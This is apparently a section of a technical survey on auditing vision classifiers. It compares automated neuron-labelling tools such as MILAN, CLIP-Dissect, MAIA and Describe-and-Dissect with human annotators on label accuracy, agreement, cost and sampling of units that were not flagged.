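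Whether a pacemaker in a chest X-ray counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. Pahde and colleagues treat it as a shortcut for an enlarged heart, since it isn't part of the heart's outline, but a cardiologist might reply that it is good evidence of heart disease. If the classifier picks out patients who should see a cardiologist, the pacemaker is relevant. If it reports the size of the heart, it may give a false alarm for a patient with a pacemaker and a normal heart, and may miss an enlarged heart in a patient without a pacemaker.

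Skin markings are a similar case. Dermatologists draw around lesions that look worrying, so the ink reflects a medical opinion. A classifier that relies on the ink will do well on hospital archives but will be of no use to a family doctor whose patient nobody has examined yet. Pahde and colleagues count such markings as artefacts because they have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the disease. This rule is defensible, but applied strictly it would also count pacemakers, and perhaps a patient's age, as artefacts.

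Colour is harder still because, as Pahde and colleagues warn, a network may represent the colours of a suspicious lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Clinicians would want to keep the lesion colours and remove the skin tone, but this may be impossible if a single unit encodes both. Before deleting such a unit, an auditor should compare how many melanomas the classifier misses on light and dark skin with the unit on and off.

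## Automated labelling compared with manual inspection

"Manual inspection" can mean a crowd worker looking at a unit's exemplars for half a minute, or a researcher generating pictures and testing one idea after another. The programs differ in a similar way. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label a unit from a fixed set of pictures, much as the crowd worker does, while MAIA runs experiments like the researcher. The meaning of a claim that a program labels units "as well as people" therefore depends on which kind of manual inspection it was compared with.

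### How far people agree with each other

Researchers often judge a program's label against a person's description, so it matters how much people's descriptions vary. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, three crowd workers described each unit after passing a short test. Given the same exemplars for a unit in ResNet-152, one wrote "chains, poles and animals", another "long, thin objects" and the third "brown snakes". An auditor of an animal classifier would be reassured by "brown snakes", but after reading "long, thin objects" would test whether the classifier mistakes garden hoses for snakes.

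The paper measures agreement with BERTScore, which pairs each word in one description with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Identical descriptions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Agreement between annotators averaged between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network.

People agree more when they only have to judge an existing label. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators look at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of 500 units and answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether CLIP-Dissect's label matched. They gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units. One said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%, so most disagreements were about partial matches.

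Crowd workers also rate labels generously. When Oikarinen and Weng asked them to rate labels from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. An average slightly above the neutral 3 is therefore weak support for a label. Some workers may have paid little attention. In a similar study by Bai and colleagues, about a quarter of the responses were inconsistent, because the worker's pick for best label was not among those they had rated highest.

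Careful annotators can be wrong too, because exemplars often suggest a pattern that isn't what the unit detects. In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns even in random mixtures of units. Agreement between annotators is not enough to confirm a label if they all looked at the same misleading exemplars.

### Comparing a program's words with a person's

MILAN's developers tested it on networks whose human descriptions they had left out of its training data. The table gives the BERTScore between each program's labels and the human descriptions, and between different annotators' descriptions.

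| Network and training pictures | Network Dissection | MILAN | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions scored higher for agreement with human descriptions than the human descriptions did with each other, but this doesn't mean MILAN describes units better than a person does. MILAN learned its phrasing from the same pool of workers, and its descriptions are more uniform than theirs. They averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4.5 words and about 4,600 for the annotators. A short, typical phrase will be fairly close to what most people write. The two sets of scores may also not be strictly comparable, since a program's label can be scored against three descriptions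 at once.

Style probably explains much of MILAN's lead over Network Dissection as well. Network Dissection gives a single word from a list, which can't closely match a phrase even when the word is correct. A version of MILAN that only captioned the exemplars, without favouring specific wording, already scored 0.27 to 0.34.

Bai and colleagues showed that such scores can mean little. They took 103 units from ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions, and compared those descriptions with several programs' labels and with a single label, "depictions", given to every unit. The table shows the average similarity as measured by two text-embedding models.

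| Label | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (MPNet) |
|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 |
| Another annotator's description | 0.788 | 0.122 |

The constant label beat all three programs on both measures and on BERTScore. CLIP-Dissect ranks last of the three programs on one of the two measures and first on the other. Bai and colleagues conclude that the human descriptions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. An auditor should therefore give little weight to how closely a method's labels match human wording, particularly when the method tends to produce vague labels.

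### Asking people to rate the labels

Having people rate labels avoids the problem of differences in wording, because a rater can accept "sofa" and "couch" equally. Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers ten exemplars and four labels for each of 1,000 units and asked them to rate each label and pick the best.

| Method | ResNet50: rating | ResNet50: picked as best | ResNet18: rating | ResNet18: picked as best |
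|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

If random words would also have scored about 2.6 here, Describe-and-Dissect beat random by about 1.5 points, CLIP-Dissect by about 1 point and the other two by 0.5 to 0.7. The order is fairly convincing, except perhaps for MILAN's place in it. Workers saw the pictures with the highest average activation, which Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect also use, but MILAN uses those with the highest maximum activation. Some workers may have rejected MILAN's labels because they were looking at different pictures from the ones it had described.

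None of the four labels came from a person, so the study can't show whether Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions would be better than a human's. The workers also saw only exemplars, so they couldn't notice labels that were too broad.

### Experts who run experiments

Rott Shaham and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a program and skilled people. They gave eight interpretability researchers the same instructions and tools as their program, MAIA. The experts wrote short programs to fetch exemplars and generate or edit pictures, then described each unit in MAIA's format. They labelled a quarter of the units, with one expert per unit.

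On the synthetic units, whose correct labels were known, crowd workers chose which of two labels was closer to the correct one:

| Comparison | First label preferred |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% |

The 53% is effectively a tie. The experts labelled about 21 of the 85 synthetic units, and ten judges made each comparison, which gives about 210 judgements. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The paper reports a margin of 0.1 points, which would require nearly a million judgements. The 73% and 83% are also hard to compare, because the 73% covers all the synthetic units and the 83% covers only the quarter that the experts labelled.

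On real units, nobody knew the correct answer, so the researchers measured how strongly pictures generated to fit each label activated the unit.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DINO, a vision transformer | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

The experts' reported average for DINO is probably too low, because the paper's figures for each layer imply about 2.75. That average would put the experts clearly ahead of MAIA on two of the three networks. In ResNet-152, the largest relative gap was in the third of four blocks, where the experts' labels scored 2.59 and each program's scored 1.28. Experts may be better at the middle layers, where units are harder to name, but they labelled only about six units in that block. In the first block, the experts did worse than either program.

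Better tools might change how MAIA ranks against the experts. With DALL-E 3 as its image generator, MAIA reached 4.64 in ResNet-152 on the units the experts labelled. However, the experts had only the weaker generator, and DALL-E 3 also generated the test images.

Sharing the same few functions makes the comparison fair, but it means the comparison tests only whether MAIA can choose and interpret experiments about as well as a researcher limited to those functions. An expert auditing a real classifier could also read the weights, look at pictures that activate the unit moderately, or ask a radiologist what an unfamiliar mark means.

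Newer studies haven't settled the matter. In the comparison by Haklay and colleagues, the agent may have memorized the experts' papers. Synthetic units avoid this problem because nobody has published an explanation of them. Bouanani and colleagues compared several labelling programs in 2026 using only automatic scores. Their results suggest that contrasting pictures improve a program's labels, but don't show whether the improved labels match a person's.

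### Errors that people and programs share

A program and a person can make the same mistake if both look only at exemplars. In the first layer of ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found a unit that probably detects blue. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "underwater", and so did the human annotators. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit for spider webs that several programs labelled as a spider, because nearly all the pictures that activated it most strongly contained a spider. The fifth-strongest showed a web without a spider. A careful person might notice that picture and test the unit on an empty web, but someone who spent only thirty seconds on the unit would probably write "spiders" too.

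Other mistakes are more typical of programs. CLIP-Dissect missed a unit that activates on white backgrounds. MILAN labelled one unit "athletes" when a person described the highlighted regions as "the crowd". Both programs focused on the main subject of the picture, and the steering experiments found much the same in labels written by newer models.

A labelling program can also repeat one mistake hundreds of times. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a ResNet50 that sorts satellite pictures into ten kinds of land. The word "fishing" appeared in the labels of 41.65% of the units in the last block, or about 850 units. Deleting all of them did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. One possible explanation is that these units never activate. Every picture would then tie at zero, so the same arbitrary pictures would rank first for each unit, and the program would describe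 those pictures every time. A person who looked at the activations would see this at once. Counting how often each label occurs is a quick way to detect such errors.

Mistakes vary more between human annotators than between runs of the same program on the same pictures. If one annotator writes "brown snakes" and two others mention long, thin objects, the disagreement is a warning that a label may be wrong. Rerunning the program is much less likely to produce such a warning. However, adding annotators won't help with an error that comes from the exemplars, such as labelling a blue detector "underwater".

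### Time and money

The table gives the time per unit and the time for the 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet50. The times per unit in the first three rows are Oikarinen and Weng's running times for five layers of that network, divided by the 3,904 units in those layers. The figure for Describe-and-Dissect comes from Bai and colleagues, who used a faster graphics card. The last row is based on the time taken by the workers who described units for MILAN.

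| Labeller | Time per unit | 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.06 seconds | 2 minutes |
| MILAN | 0.9 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Network Dissection | over 3.7 seconds | over 2 hours |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 39 seconds | 22 hours |
| Crowd worker, one description | 30 seconds | 17 hours |

A crowd worker was therefore slightly faster than Describe-and-Dissect. At the $0.08 workers received per description, describing each of the 2,048 units once would cost $164, and describing each three times would cost $492. Running an agent on every unit would cost roughly $6,000 at the price Li and colleagues reported. The programs also depend on human labour, since MILAN needed about 60,000 human descriptions before it could label anything. At 30 seconds and $0.08 each, these took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800.

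Expert inspection takes far longer. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that their experts typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones, but they don't report how long a round took. If a round took three minutes, a typical unit would take 21 minutes and the whole block over 700 hours. An expert can realistically examine only a few dozen units in an audit, so the auditor needs a good way to choose them.

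### The units that nobody reviews

A program can label every unit, but its vocabulary, probe images and labelling model limit the labels it can give. A person covers far fewer units but can notice something that nobody listed in advance, such as the palm trees in the ox classifier. The program can flag suspicious units for a person to review, but this can still miss problems, as a hypothetical audit shows.

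Suppose a classifier has 1,000 units, and 40 of them respond to a background that biases it. The program's labels mention the background for 24 of these 40 and, wrongly, for 19 other units. A person reviews the 43 flagged units and correctly dismisses the 19. Every remaining flag is right, but the audit has found only 60% of the relevant units. Reviewing the 43 more carefully won't reveal the other 16, because they are among the 957 units that the program didn't flag, under labels such as "dog" or "fur".

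To estimate how many relevant units the program missed, the auditor can have someone inspect a random sample of the unflagged ones. In a sample of 300, the expected number of relevant units is

300 × 16 / 957 = 5.0

The chance of finding none is about 0.2%. If the person finds five, the auditor can scale this up to an estimate of 16 in all, although the true number could be from about 7 to 33. At 30 seconds per unit, inspecting the sample takes two and a half hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the 43 flagged units.

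Suppose instead that the person finds none. If a share r of the unflagged units were relevant, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none of them is about (1 − r)³⁰⁰. For r = 0.01 this is 0.049, so with 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only rates above about 1%, and nine or ten of the 957 unflagged units could still be relevant. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample covering nearly a third of those units, lowers the limit to seven.

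These limits hold only if the person recognises every relevant unit, which is unlikely if they only glance at the exemplars. If they recognise 70% of relevant units, the expected number of finds falls from 5 to 3.5, and when they find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. The auditor can estimate the share they recognise by secretly adding known relevant units to the sample and counting how many the person identifies.

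Random sampling also gives every unit the same chance of being inspected, although one unit with a large weight can affect the class scores more than a dozen with small ones. The auditor should have someone inspect all the units that contribute most to those scores, whatever their labels, and sample only from the rest.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA's explanations don't formally verify how a system behaves, and that finding no problem isn't evidence that there is none. Sampling partly addresses their concern by giving an upper limit on how many recognisable units the program missed, but it can't do the same for a bias spread so thinly over many units that none looks suspicious.

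### Dividing the work

Given the effort each method takes, an auditor could reasonably use a fast program on every unit, people with a little training on a few hundred, and experts on the few that seem to matter most. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents automatic labels as a complement to careful expert review, and its blurred-face audit combined the two.

People can use the program's scores to choose which units to inspect. Oikarinen and Weng found that when a label's match to its unit scored above a cut-off, their evaluators gave it an average of 0.75, with "yes" counted as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. Labels below the cut-off averaged 0.53. They set the cut-off partly from the evaluators' answers, so the difference may be smaller on another network. Still, a low score is a good reason for a person to inspect a unit that contributes substantially to a class, even if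 its label seems harmless.

Reviewers should describe a unit before they see the program's label, since crowd workers rated even random words 2.61 out of 5 as labels. The auditor should also show reviewers pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the unit's activations, along with some similar pictures that don't activate it. In Oikarinen and Weng's examples, labels fitted the top 0.1% of pictures well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label.

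Two reviewers should look at each unit independently, and an expert can then examine the units they disagree about. An agent could run the first experiments on the disputed units and pass its log to the expert.

When the sample includes relevant units that the program missed, the auditor can use their labels to decide where to look next. If four of the five missed units are labelled "outdoor scene", the auditor should have someone review every unit with that label, add more specific background words to the program's list, and run the program again. The next check needs a new random sample, because the auditor has already used the first one to improve the search.
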